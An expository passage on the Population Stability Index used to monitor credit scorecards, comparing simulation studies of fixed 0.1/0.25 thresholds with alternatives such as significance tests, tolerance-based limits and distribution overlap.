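Potgieter and colleagues estimated some of those rates by simulation. The table shows how often the PSI reached 0.25 when the borrowers hadn't changed and when they had changed by a true PSI of 0.1.

| Borrowers | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | True PSI of 0.1, 5 bands | True PSI of 0.1, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
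| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 borrowers and ten bands, a bank following the rule would consider rebuilding a sound model almost a quarter of the time. This happens because random variation alone produces an average PSI of about (bands − 1) / borrowers, which is 9 / 50 = 0.18 here, well above the first limit, but only 0.018 with 500 borrowers.

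The researchers also criticize the rule for missing real changes in large portfolios. This criticism is less convincing because a true PSI of 0.1 is well below the limit of 0.25. Whether the bank should rebuild its model after such a change depends on how much worse the model's predictions become, which the simulation doesn't measure.

KL divergence between two language models avoids this bias because the program reads both next-token distributions in full instead of estimating them from counts. The more important parallel is that the index is weakly connected to the outcome.

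du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, simulated 10,000 borrowers whose average probability of default was 9.92 percent. In one scenario, the share with no credit cards at other banks fell from 50 to 30 percent, and the share with one card rose from 30 to 50 percent. The PSI for this characteristic was 0.20, so the rule called for investigation. But a change in another characteristic offset the effect, and the average probability of default moved only to 9.69 percent.

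In another scenario, six characteristics each shifted by about 5 percentage points. None of them had a PSI above 0.025, so the rule required no action, although the average probability of default rose to 10.67 percent. (An unchanged population gave 10.08 percent, so part of these differences may be chance.)

### Alternatives to the 0.1 and 0.25 limits

A significance test is one alternative to fixed limits. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) adds uncertainty estimates to the PSI so that a bank can control its rate of false alarms. With large samples, however, such a test can flag differences too small to matter, as can a significance test on benchmark answers. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose 100,000 customers go from 50 percent men to 50.5 percent. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.0015, although few bankers would consider the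 change important.

Potgieter and colleagues instead have the bank choose two error rates and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable change in any band's share of borrowers. The first error rate is the chance of rebuilding the model when every change is within the tolerance. The second is the chance of taking no action when the changes are a set multiple of the tolerance, such as twice as large. In their banking examples, they set these rates at 5 and 10 percent. The limits then follow from the tolerance, the number of borrowers and the number of bands.

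This is close to setting a margin in advance, except that the recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 50 borrowers in five bands, the tolerance is about 2 borrowers per band, or 4 percent of the portfolio. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, it is about 15 per band, or 0.15 percent. The researchers tie the tolerance to sampling error partly to keep their approximation valid. But a given percentage change doesn't cause a bank greater losses per borrower when it has more borrowers, so a margin based on consequences wouldn't shrink this way.

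du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest reporting the overlap between the old and new distributions, Σ min(p, q), which is the same formula as the expected acceptance rate for language models. Its advantage is that people without statistical training can understand it. When a characteristic shifted by 5 percentage points in the simulation, the overlap was usually close to 0.95, whereas the PSI could differ by a factor of more than two between shifts of that size.

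Some still defend the old rule. du Pisanie and colleagues write that rules of thumb and significance tests both have "some merit", since the rules are hard to justify statistically but p-values are of doubtful use with very large samples. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide from the widely used statistics program Minitab, calls a PSI of 0.1 a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one. It also says that the index tends to rise with sample size, whereas random variation alone makes it fall as samples grow.

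Minitab advises users to consider changing the thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance. A bank could do this once it knew who had defaulted, by counting the scorecards that had a low PSI but predicted badly and those that had a high PSI but predicted well. Neither PSI nor the newer measures can replace that comparison. Du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed shows how a change in the borrowers affects the model's overall predictions.
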